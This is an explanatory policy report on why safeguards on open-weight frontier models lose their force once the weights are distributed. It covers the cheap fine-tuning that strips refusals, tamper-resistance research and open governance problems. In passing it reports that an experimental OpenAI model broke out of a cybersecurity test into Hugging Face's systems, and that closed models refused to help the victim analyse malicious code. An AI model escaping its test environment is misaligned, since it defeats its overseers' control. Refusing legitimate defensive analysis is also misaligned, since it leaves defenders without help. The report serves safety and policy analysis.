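# Why safeguards on frontier AI models are hard to enforce after release: open problems in technology and policy

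## Model weights, safeguards and ways of releasing a model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate software to detect misuse. Most frontier models run on machines controlled by the developer or a hosting partner, and the public uses them through an app or a paid API. Some developers instead publish the trained model as a file that anyone may download. Researchers and companies value these open-weight models because they can study them, adapt them and run them on private data without sending it to anyone else. But anyone who has the file can also avoid most of the developer's protections, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Engineers have tried to build protections that still work after the model is downloaded, and governments have begun to write rules for releasing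 models this way, but neither effort has so far restored the control that a closed service allows.

### What the weights are

A language model converts text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model's weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly makes small adjustments to improve the model's predictions, across trillions of tokens. The trained weights contain whatever the model has learned, though nobody can simply read it from them. People usually call weights "parameters" when counting them.

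Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, requires a copy of the weights, a program to do the arithmetic (good ones are free) and enough memory. The memory needed is roughly the number of weights times the space each one takes up. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these two open-weight models has 116.8 billion weights, most of them compressed to 4.25 bits each, so the file is about 61 gibibytes and fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs in 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Like most large models today, both are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights for each token (5.1 billion in the larger model). This reduces the arithmetic but doesn't save much memory, because the next token may need a different fraction.

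Larger models need more hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even when compressed, needed at least eight top-end chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Renting costs less up front. Either way, the expense is tiny compared with the cost of making a model. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model, equivalent to running one chip for about 240 years, and anyone can download the result for free.

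Fine-tuning trains a model further, starting from its finished weights, and needs far less data and computing than the original training. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and a law firm might use it to teach a model its house style. Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about eight times what it takes to load the compressed model. Some methods need less because they adjust only a small set of weights. Developers also fine-tune models to refuse certain requests, and someone else with the weights can use the same method to remove those refusals.

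### Where safeguards sit

Some safeguards are in the weights themselves. The familiar one is refusal training, which OpenAI used to make the gpt-oss models turn down requests for illicit advice and withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal. Another is to limit what a model learns. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training text, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI made similar cuts to cyberattack material before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026. Such cuts can still leave a model with much of the ability they target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

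Other safeguards belong to the system around the model. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs, rate limits cap how much one user can generate, and monitoring searches the logs for patterns of misuse. The operator can also close an account. These safeguards are software on the operator's machines, separate from the weights.

The remaining safeguards are procedural: use policies, licences, and customer identity checks, known in the industry as "know your customer" after the practice in banking. They work by threatening people with loss of access or legal action, so they depend on somebody noticing the breach. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of Responsible AI Licences, which set conditions on how people use a model and leave the owner to pursue anyone who breaks them. Procedural and system-level safeguards overlap, since an account ban enforces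 a use policy, but the distinction is useful once a model leaves its developer's control.

### One request on a closed service and on a private copy

Suppose someone wants a model to write code for breaking into a hospital's network. On a closed service, they must first open an account, which means accepting a use policy that forbids this and, on some services, verifying their identity. An input filter then checks the request and may block it before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the safeguards in the weights apply. Refusal training makes a refusal the most likely output, and if clever wording gets past that, gaps in the model's knowledge may make the code useless. An output filter checks the answer before the service returns it. The person can rephrase and try again, but only as often as the rate limit allows. The service logs each attempt, and monitoring may find a pattern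 across messages that no filter would detect in a single one, in which case the company can close the account.

The developer of a closed model can repair it for all users at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April 2025, when outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. A closed service can therefore rely on safeguards that are each imperfect, because an attacker has to get past several of them, repeatedly, and an attack that works may be blocked within days.

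If the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private machine, the developer never sees the requests and cannot log them, limit their rate or close the person's account. A licence may still prohibit the attack, but the developer will learn of the breach only if the damage comes to light and someone traces it back to the model. The developer may have published filters along with the weights, but the person can leave them switched off, which Casper and colleagues call trivial.

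Once a model's weights are released, the only safeguards the developer can still rely on are those in the weights themselves. The model may still refuse harmful requests, and it lacks whatever it never learned, which could be enough to stop a casual user. A more determined user can try any number of prompts unobserved or fine-tune the copy. If the developer later finds a weakness and publishes a corrected version, the old copy still works as before. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

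Many people who use open-weight models never download them. They send requests to a company that runs the model on its own machines. That company can filter and log requests and ban users, much as the original developer would, but it decides whether to do so. OpenAI tells businesses in its model card that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. The same open-weight model can therefore have strong safeguards in one deployment and none in another.

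### Open weights, open source and access

These models are usually not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with the code anyone needs to rebuild the program. Rebuilding a model takes the training code and the training data, or at least a thorough description of the data, and developers rarely release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. Some releases are more complete. For example, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, the data and the training code.

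The missing parts are very important to researchers, who cannot check what dangerous material a model was trained on without a record of it. Someone who wants to misuse the model can largely do without them, because inference and fine-tuning need the weights, which the developer has released.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues distinguish "release", whether a developer makes some part of a system available, from "access", whether a given person can use it in practice. Access depends on resources such as chips and money, on technical usability, and on utility, such as whether the model handles the person's language. In early 2025, Llama 3.1 405B was free to download but needed very expensive hardware to run, while anybody could query GPT-4, a closed model, for $10 per million tokens of input. In that sense the closed model was more accessible, at least until a hosting company offered Llama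 as a similar service for $5. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues also point out that a friendly interface makes both open and closed models easier to use for malicious people with few technical skills.

### The gradient of release

Much of this vocabulary comes from a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. Solaiman wanted to move beyond a simple choice between open and closed. The paper looks at systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 and arranges their release methods along a six-level gradient. The last column below is an addition to Solaiman's scheme.

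| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer still withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | Outsiders have none |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months | Until the weights go out |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or API | A connection for other programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Yes |
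| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM | No |

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Solaiman also separates the model itself from components that help outsiders analyse risk, such as training data and evaluation results, and from components that help them replicate the model, such as training code. A developer can publish much of one group and little of another.

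As release becomes more open along the gradient, outsiders can audit a system more easily and its developer has less control over it. Solaiman presents this as a gradual trade-off, which is probably right for research. But safeguards become sharply harder to enforce between the fourth level, API access, and the fifth, downloadable weights, because a developer can change the terms of an API at any time but loses that ability once it publishes the weights. Solaiman notes that cloud access makes it easier to track users and enforce rate limits, whereas downloading makes it easier to disable content filters and harder to enforce licences. Restricting downloads to approved people does not reliably prevent wider access, since they can pass the file on. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked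 them after 12 days.

Among the language models in Solaiman's survey, those with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, and the more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. That pattern no longer holds, as the largest open-weight models of 2026 have more than 400 times as many parameters as a six-billion-parameter model.

### The main open-weight models

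Four families come up again and again in research on open weights from 2025 and 2026:

- gpt-oss is OpenAI's pair of models from August 2025, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.
- DeepSeek V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters and a Flash version with 284 billion, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) sets out.
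- GLM-5 comes from Z.ai, also Chinese, and is aimed at long programming tasks. Z.ai first offered it anonymously, *GLM-5* (2026) recounts, to get opinions that owed nothing to the brand.
- Kimi K3 is Moonshot AI's model, with nearly 3 trillion parameters.

Newer models have already overtaken most of these. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under its own licence on 4 September 2026, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models. The French company Mistral followed in late October with the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro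 model weights* (2026). On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which customers can run on their own hardware or adapt with their own data (Amazon, 2026). It has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model Amazon developed in-house, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. At the start of December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model, about three months behind the best public closed models by the measure Raschka (2026) uses in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Ergo was the strongest American open-weight model.

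## Why safeguards lose their force once weights are distributed

Publishing a model's weights leaves its safeguards in place. Someone who downloads gpt-oss and asks it for malware will most likely still get a refusal, but OpenAI can no longer enforce that refusal. To enforce a safeguard, a developer must be able to notice breaches and stop or undo them, without unmanageable expense or effort.

Safety plans for frontier models often assume that the developer has all three abilities. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of one older plan of this kind would survive an open-weight release. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and at Z.ai, which develops GLM-5, so this is partly an open-weight developer's own account. For models of intermediate risk, that plan relied on customer identity checks, API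 filters and oversight of where people deploy the model. All of these require control of the interface between the user and the model, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights.

### The argument in five premises

Casper and colleagues' account of why open-weight models are hard to manage can be put as an argument with five premises:

1. Whoever holds the weights controls how the model runs.
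2. The holder can change the weights cheaply.
3. Nobody can recall the copies.
4. The developer cannot see private use.
5. Many parties, in many countries, share responsibility for the model.

If all five are true, a developer cannot enforce a safeguard against a person who has the weights and wants to remove it. This conclusion does not cover how effective the safeguard is for everyone else.

Whoever controls how the model runs can leave out filters, rate limits and logs, so the developer can no longer step in while somebody is using it. They can also leave out labelling. A company that generates images through an API can attach a watermark or metadata tag to every one, as Tse and colleagues point out, but someone running the model locally can choose not to. A criminal group with a private server has this independence too, but many people want it for good reasons. *The End of the Foundation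 Model Era* (2026) gives the example of a government that runs gpt-oss on a classified network with no outside connection, and has no relationship with OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate.

Safeguards in the weights themselves lose their force mainly because they are cheap to remove. Developers spend millions of dollars on safety measures, but in tests published in May 2026, the Financial Times stripped the safeguards from one of Meta's open-weight models in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a syndicated version of the newspaper's report, describes the tests. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a study in which researchers managed to tamper with all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. Removing safeguards used to take time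 and deep expertise, but WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that it became much more accessible within a few months in 2026.

Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, a defence can at most make removing them difficult. Tamper-resistant training is meant to do this. If it worked well enough, the second premise would be false in practice, even though a rich and patient attacker could still succeed.

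Because nobody can recall the copies, the developer also loses the ability to intervene after release. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot reverse the release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such models as a shared international problem because a release in one country reaches all the others, and it warns that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

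When people run a model privately, its developer usually cannot detect misuse, so legal threats lose much of their force. Meta's licence prohibited military use, for instance, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes. The developer also learns little about ordinary use. It may not find out which groups depend on its model or where the model gives bad advice, which makes it hard for anyone to weigh the benefits of a release against the harms.

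A closed model usually has one company behind it, but an open-weight model may pass through a long series of people who fine-tune it, merge it with another model, compress it and upload it again, often in different countries. Any of them can introduce a fault or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), and Casper and colleagues note that this makes it harder to determine who is accountable. Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who is legally responsible when somebody modifies a model for harmful purposes after its release.

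*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly licence restrictions disappear from public records as new models are made from existing ones. The study used an October 2025 snapshot of 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face, which yielded about a million links between a model and one made from it. It followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models whose licences restricted use on ethical grounds, for up to ten steps. The share of descendants that visibly carried a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, a rate that would leave about a fifth after three. At seven steps, the public record was good enough to determine which restrictions applied for only 9% of models.

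A missing notice doesn't necessarily cancel a legal obligation, so those 91% of models may still be restricted, but a developer who wanted to enforce the terms would first have to reconstruct each model's ancestry. Openness doesn't make this inevitable, since Xu and colleagues found that restrictive licences on Python packages did not fade with distance in the same way. Software packages declare their dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's abilities but not its licence.

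### How OpenAI repaired GPT-4o, and why it could not have withdrawn gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two of OpenAI's models: GPT-4o, which is closed, and gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI repaired GPT-4o in less than a week, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began rolling out a flawed update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. It monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

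OpenAI had all three abilities here, and it needed them because its checks before the launch had missed the flaw. The model did well on the standard evaluations. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users, who apparently liked being flattered. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The flaw became obvious only after the public started using the model, when OpenAI could still see it and act.

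Suppose that gpt-oss-120b had contained the same flaw. OpenAI could have published corrected weights, asked Hugging Face to take down the old ones and warned the companies hosting the model. But it could not have changed the copies on other people's machines, which would have kept the flaw unless those people chose to install the correction. The model had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. That figure overstates the number of users, because one company's servers may download the same file many times, but it still implies many copies in places OpenAI doesn't know about.

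Many people who hold a copy of a released model would probably switch to a corrected version if the developer offered one. A business whose chatbot flatters customers into bad decisions, for example, has good reason to update it. The developer's inability to recall a model is most harmful when holders prefer the old version, perhaps because the new one refuses more requests.

Some users choose open weights because the developer cannot interfere. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists as a benefit that providers can't change or retire a model that others depend on. A hospital that has spent months testing a model may not want its supplier to change it, even if such changes are usually improvements.

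### Closed models fail too

Closed models may be no better protected. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Some evidence also suggests that keeping the weights private does not make a model better at refusing. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. About a third of the responses gave real assistance. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open-weight, were the safest. The pilot included only four closed models and asked each question once, so it cannot support a confident ranking of the two groups, but its results do not suggest that open-weight models are inherently bad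 at refusing.

These results measure whether a safeguard holds against one or several attempts, but enforcement also includes what happens afterwards. The operator of a closed service logs each attempt and can close the account or block the technique for everyone. In an extreme case it can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after a US government directive in June 2026. Someone with a private copy can make as many attempts as they like unobserved, or use a version with the safeguards removed. The two such versions in the pilot complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

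Closed weights make enforcement possible but don't ensure it. An operator may not read its logs, or may see a request without being able to tell what the customer will do with the answer. Tse and colleagues admit that the contrast between open and closed weights is less clear-cut in practice than in principle.

Letting customers fine-tune a closed model also blurs the distinction between open and closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights leaves the more fundamental weakness untouched, because that weakness affects any model that customers can fine-tune. Gomes is right about the weakness, but an altered closed model stays on the provider's machines. The provider can inspect the training data, monitor the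 altered model, delete it or stop offering fine-tuning. It has none of these options once the weights are on someone else's computer.

Gomes also argues that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering an alternative, people may turn to informal channels or foreign providers, where there is even less oversight. That could well happen, and it matters for policy, but it doesn't help developers enforce safeguards on copies already distributed.

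Closed models can also be stolen or imitated. A thief who copies a closed model's weights has everything that someone who downloads an open model has, and the developer can do just as little about it, because enforcement depends on who holds the weights. Theft is harder than downloading, though, and reaches fewer people unless the thief publishes the weights. Imitation, usually called distillation, means training a new model on an existing model's answers. The imitator ends up with its own weights and none of the original service's filters or monitoring. But it has to collect the answers through that service, where the operator may detect the traffic and cut it off.

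### Large models, old models and ordinary users

The biggest open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at gpt-oss's level of compression it would fill about 1.5 terabytes, and just loading it would take nineteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Tse and colleagues accept that the risk of deliberate misuse of frontier models therefore comes mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and fine-tuning such models takes expertise as well as hardware. This seriously limits the argument, at least for now.

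A model's size limits who can run it, however, not what it will do. *Guardrails Under Test* describes size as "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". A single group with the means could remove a large model's safeguards and host it as a service in a country that doesn't object, and customers would need only an account. Running costs are no great obstacle to such a service. The UK AI Security Institute compared the cost of running models on a long simulated cyberattack, using the developers' advertised prices. A run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, against an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Prices for any given level of ability have also tended to fall sharply. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that using a model as good as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024.

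The largest models are so big that most of their users turn to hosting companies, which can enforce safeguards if they choose to.

Old copies of open-weight models can still matter, even though few people would choose one from 2023 today. An old model becomes unattractive to a malicious user only when a better one is available without effective safeguards. As long as all the better models are closed and well guarded, the old copy remains the best unguarded tool available, and if a better model is released with open weights, nobody can recall that one either.

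Moreover, a model does not become less capable as it ages. If it could help a novice break into a certain kind of network in June, it can still do so in December unless someone has secured the network. The UK AI Security Institute therefore treats the lag between open-weight and closed models as time for defenders to prepare. In July 2026 it estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A copy becomes safer with age if defenders use that time, which is easier to imagine for software, where they can patch flaws, than for biology.

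Most people who download a model never tamper with it. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users, who don't modify weights; skilled developers, who can fine-tune on a single machine; professional teams, who can retrain the whole model; and organisations with resources like the original developer's. They argue that the interaction between these groups matters more than any one group. A professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download as easily as the original.

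Many models with their safeguards removed are already available. The maker of one tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, according to The Irish Times. These are the maker's own figures, and a download is not evidence of a crime. But the harm is well documented in at least one area. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

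People also have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The closed models' safeguards hindered the victim, and OpenAI temporarily lost control of its model even though it had not released the weights.

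Some users weaken safeguards without meaning to. Fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's refusals, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often fail to flag the change. A company might adapt a model to its own documents, find that it works well, and never discover that it now answers questions it used to refuse. Counting only the people who tamper deliberately therefore underestimates the share who end up with weakened safeguards.

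### What a safeguard can do without enforcement

Safeguards on open-weight models still have some value. The University of Waterloo study found that present defences are not strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe in the hands of anyone who chooses to modify it. But a safeguard that fails against the most determined attacker can still do some good by stopping others. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, no current method offers hard guarantees, but several can meaningfully reduce risk, especially in combination.

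Anyone can switch off the content filters published with an open-weight model, but the UK AI Security Institute still considers them worth including. They protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and give companies something to build into their products. Limits on what an AI agent may do on a computer work similarly. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. A careful business can set up these protections around an open-weight model, but a malicious one won't.

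Some measures can still limit the spread and use of a dangerous model after its weights are distributed. Removing it from the main download sites slows the spread of new copies, though it does nothing about existing ones. A safer replacement can also make the old model obsolete sooner, at least among people who just want a good model.

How much such partial measures help depends on the harm. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and its default refusals deter 900 of them. If all 1,000 would have written scam emails of about the same quality, the refusals prevent nine tenths of the harm. If they wanted to build a biological weapon, the refusals reduce the risk by much less, because the 900 who gave up at the first refusal were probably the least likely to succeed.

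Because developers lose control of a model once its weights are released, Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, whose operator has further protections to fall back on. They also want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do through fine-tuning, not by how it behaves at release.

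## The open problems researchers have identified

A developer who wants to judge a model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do needs reliable tests, and no standard ones exist yet. Many proposed rules for AI face a similar difficulty, because people can agree on an aim before the tools to achieve it exist. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024; published version 2025) catalogues such gaps in 38 problem areas, with 101 example questions for researchers. It covers AI governance as a whole, and much of it assumes that somebody still controls the model. Casper and colleagues' 2026 paper lists 16 problems specific to open-weight models.

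### What technical work contributes to governance

Reuel and colleagues define technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support making, carrying out and enforcing decisions about AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act illustrates the need for it. The article requires AI-generated media to be detectable, which Reuel and colleagues thought was impossible with the methods of the time.

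Researchers describe three uses for this work. It can identify where governance is needed, as when someone who follows progress in AI video predicts a rise in deepfakes. It can help policymakers choose between measures, since technical details may determine whether registration or disclosure works better. It can also improve the available options by making a rule enforceable. For example, if auditors could evaluate a model reliably without seeing its weights, it would be easier to require outside audits of companies that keep their weights secret.

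Research on open-weight models is useful in three ways. Measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones helps estimate how soon a dangerous ability will be public. Testing how well a model withstands tampering helps in deciding whether to release it. Making models resistant to harmful modification would let developers publish weights that are otherwise too risky to release.

Reuel and colleagues arrange their catalogue as a grid of "capacities" and "targets". A capacity is something that people need to be able to do in order to govern AI:

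- Assessment is evaluating AI systems and their effects on society.
- Access is letting outsiders study and use systems, data and computing power.
- Verification is checking claims about a system, such as what data a developer trained it on.
- Security is protecting systems from theft, tampering and misuse.

Each of these capacities can apply to four targets: data, compute (chips and data centres), models and algorithms, and deployment. For example, one problem in verifying compute is how to prove where a chip is. Two further capacities span all four targets. Operationalization means turning laws and principles into concrete procedures and standards, and ecosystem monitoring means following how AI develops and spreads.

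Reuel and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should use these tools, many of which are speculative. They also warn that some of the aims conflict. Broad access to a model can undermine its security, and hardware that monitors large training runs could also be used to spy on people with legitimate uses for their chips.

### Which solutions would still work after release

The catalogue doesn't sort problems by how a developer releases a model. Sorted that way, they fall roughly into six groups:

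| What happens to a solution once the weights are public | Examples from the catalogue |
|---|---|
| It does not reach private copies | Detecting attacks on a model, authorising dual-use requests, studying user logs, correcting a deployed model |
| It lasts until somebody removes it | Modification-resistant models, unlearning |
| It works only on chips that include it | Licences that a chip checks before it runs a model |
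| It has nothing left to protect | Preventing theft of the weights, shared model governance |
| It works much as before | Evaluations, incident reporting, supply-chain mapping |
| Nobody needs it any more | Giving outside researchers access to the model, keeping old versions available |

Publishing a model's weights gives outside researchers the deep access they struggle to get to closed models. It also makes experiments easier to repeat, because a downloaded copy stays the same, while companies often update hosted models without notice.

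### Six problems on which policies depend

Modification-resistant models would probably do the most to safeguard open-weight models. Users could fine-tune such a model for ordinary purposes but not harmful ones. Researchers have tried to make harmful fine-tuning prohibitively expensive and to make models bad at learning from harmful data, but in 2024 Reuel and colleagues thought these methods were too new to trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes their real-world effectiveness as a key evidence gap.

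Policy proposals already depend on progress in making safeguards durable. Özcan and colleagues want developers to invest in safeguards that keep working after people distribute and modify a model, though they concede that the methods are at an early stage. Tse and colleagues sort models into three risk zones, which determine whether a developer should publish the weights, restrict or stage the release, or suspend it. The remaining risk depends largely on whether a model's safety training would survive further training, and they warn that current tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

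Dual-use requests are hard to authorise because some abilities help both attackers and defenders. Security professionals may need a model that can find flaws in software, so removing that ability altogether would hinder their work. Reuel and colleagues suggest detecting every request for such an ability and answering only people who have proved their credentials. This was hypothetical in 2024. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both required organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

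Reserving dangerous capabilities for vetted users is becoming practical on closed services, although it is still difficult to tell a defender's request from an attacker's. With open-weight models, the restriction lasts only until the weights are published. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3's most sensitive features, then published the weights. Developers cannot check who is using a downloaded model unless they tie it to special hardware or encrypt it, and Tse and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated either at frontier scale.

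User logs would help researchers learn how a model affects people, and a court may need them when a user comes to harm. Reuel and colleagues knew of no provider that had made its logs widely available. Outsiders need a way to analyse logs without exposing users. It is also unclear who should supply the logs when one company develops the model and another runs the app. Other fields have made more progress. The British platform OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse patients' health records while hiding the raw data, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give independent researchers access to data. A similar rule for AI would depend on solving the privacy problem first. It could cover companies that host open-weight models, but it would reveal little about how people use those models privately.

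Deployment corrections are the steps an operator takes after finding a flaw in a model already in use. Reuel and colleagues list five kinds: restricting certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a capability, prohibiting a use, and shutting the model down. Even on a closed service, a shutdown can disrupt every business that relies on the model, and researchers don't yet know how to limit the damage. A law that lets a regulator order a company to correct or withdraw a dangerous model depends on good methods for doing so. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't impose any of the five corrections on private copies, so such an order could reach only download sites and hosting companies.

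Shared model governance means dividing control of a model so that it can be trained or run only if all parties agree. State-backed institutes in different countries might want this for a joint project. One method gives each party some of the weights. Another encrypts the calculation, which made it about 100 times slower in the best systems Reuel and colleagues knew of. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can prove which program it is running, might also work. All of these methods need more convincing demonstrations before governments can base an agreement on them. They also depend on keeping the full weights secret, so they are useful only before the weights are released.

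Supply-chain mapping means recording who supplied the data, who trained the model and who changed it. A court may need this information to decide who is liable when a model reproduces copyrighted material. Nobody yet has a reliable way to log every contribution from data collection to deployment. Mapping can continue after release because it doesn't require control over copies of the model. It matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones because so many people modify open-weight models.

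Existing records are poor. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined 1,253 fine-tuned versions of and adapters (sets of additional weights) for Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model. A keyword filter selected 521 of their model cards, the descriptions published alongside models. Among these, a language model identified 422 that described the model's task but only 60 that mentioned safety measures or intentions. The filter may have missed some relevant cards, but it is unlikely to have missed hundreds.

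### Sixteen problems specific to open weights

Casper and colleagues chose their problems by a narrower test. They include a safeguard only if it uses machine-learning methods, applies to open-weight releases and is not trivial for users to disable. This excludes content filters, customer identity checks, use policies and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues consider such measures important too. The remaining problems fall into five groups:

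| Group | Open questions | Closest areas in Reuel and colleagues' catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (3) | Which harms does filtering prevent? How can developers filter data at scale, across languages and media? How do abilities emerge from training data, including harmless data? | Identifying problematic data, tracing behaviour to data |
| Training methods (3) | How can unlearning resist tampering? How can developers change a model's beliefs without side effects? Can a model resist using harmful information that it looks up? | Modification-resistant models, unlearning |
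| Evaluation (4) | What would a rigorous tampering test look like? Which modifications reveal the worst case? Which attacks and defences are worth testing? How can anyone test thousands of models? | Reliable evaluations, efficient evaluations |
| Deployment (3) | Can users reconstruct the hidden part of a split model? Can split models become cheaper and faster? Are hardware locks or encryption practical? | Shared model governance, hardware security |
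| Provenance (3) | How can watermarks survive modification? How can researchers infer the ancestry of models at scale? Can developers prove how they trained a model? | Tracking versions, proof of learning, supply-chain mapping |

A split model runs partly on the user's device and partly on the developer's server.

The two lists overlap most on modification, unlearning and provenance. Stephen Casper and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both, so the overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it might appear. The lists differ partly because of their scope. Reuel and colleagues include technical safety work only where it supports governance, whereas such work makes up most of Casper and colleagues' list. User logs, dual-use authorisation and deployment corrections depend on an operator, so they have no real counterpart among Casper and colleagues' 16 problems. Compute accounts for eight of Reuel and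 colleagues' 38 areas but appears in the other list only in the question about hardware locks. Reuel and colleagues say little about testing deliberately modified models.

Only the six problems on data and training concern safeguards that would protect a released model directly. Solving the evaluation problems would show developers how much protection those safeguards give. The deployment problems concern withholding part of a model or locking it. Casper and colleagues accept that such releases are not open-weight in the usual sense, but include them as intermediate steps during which a developer can watch how people use the model and still change its plans. Provenance methods can help trace a harmful copy but can't stop anyone from running it.

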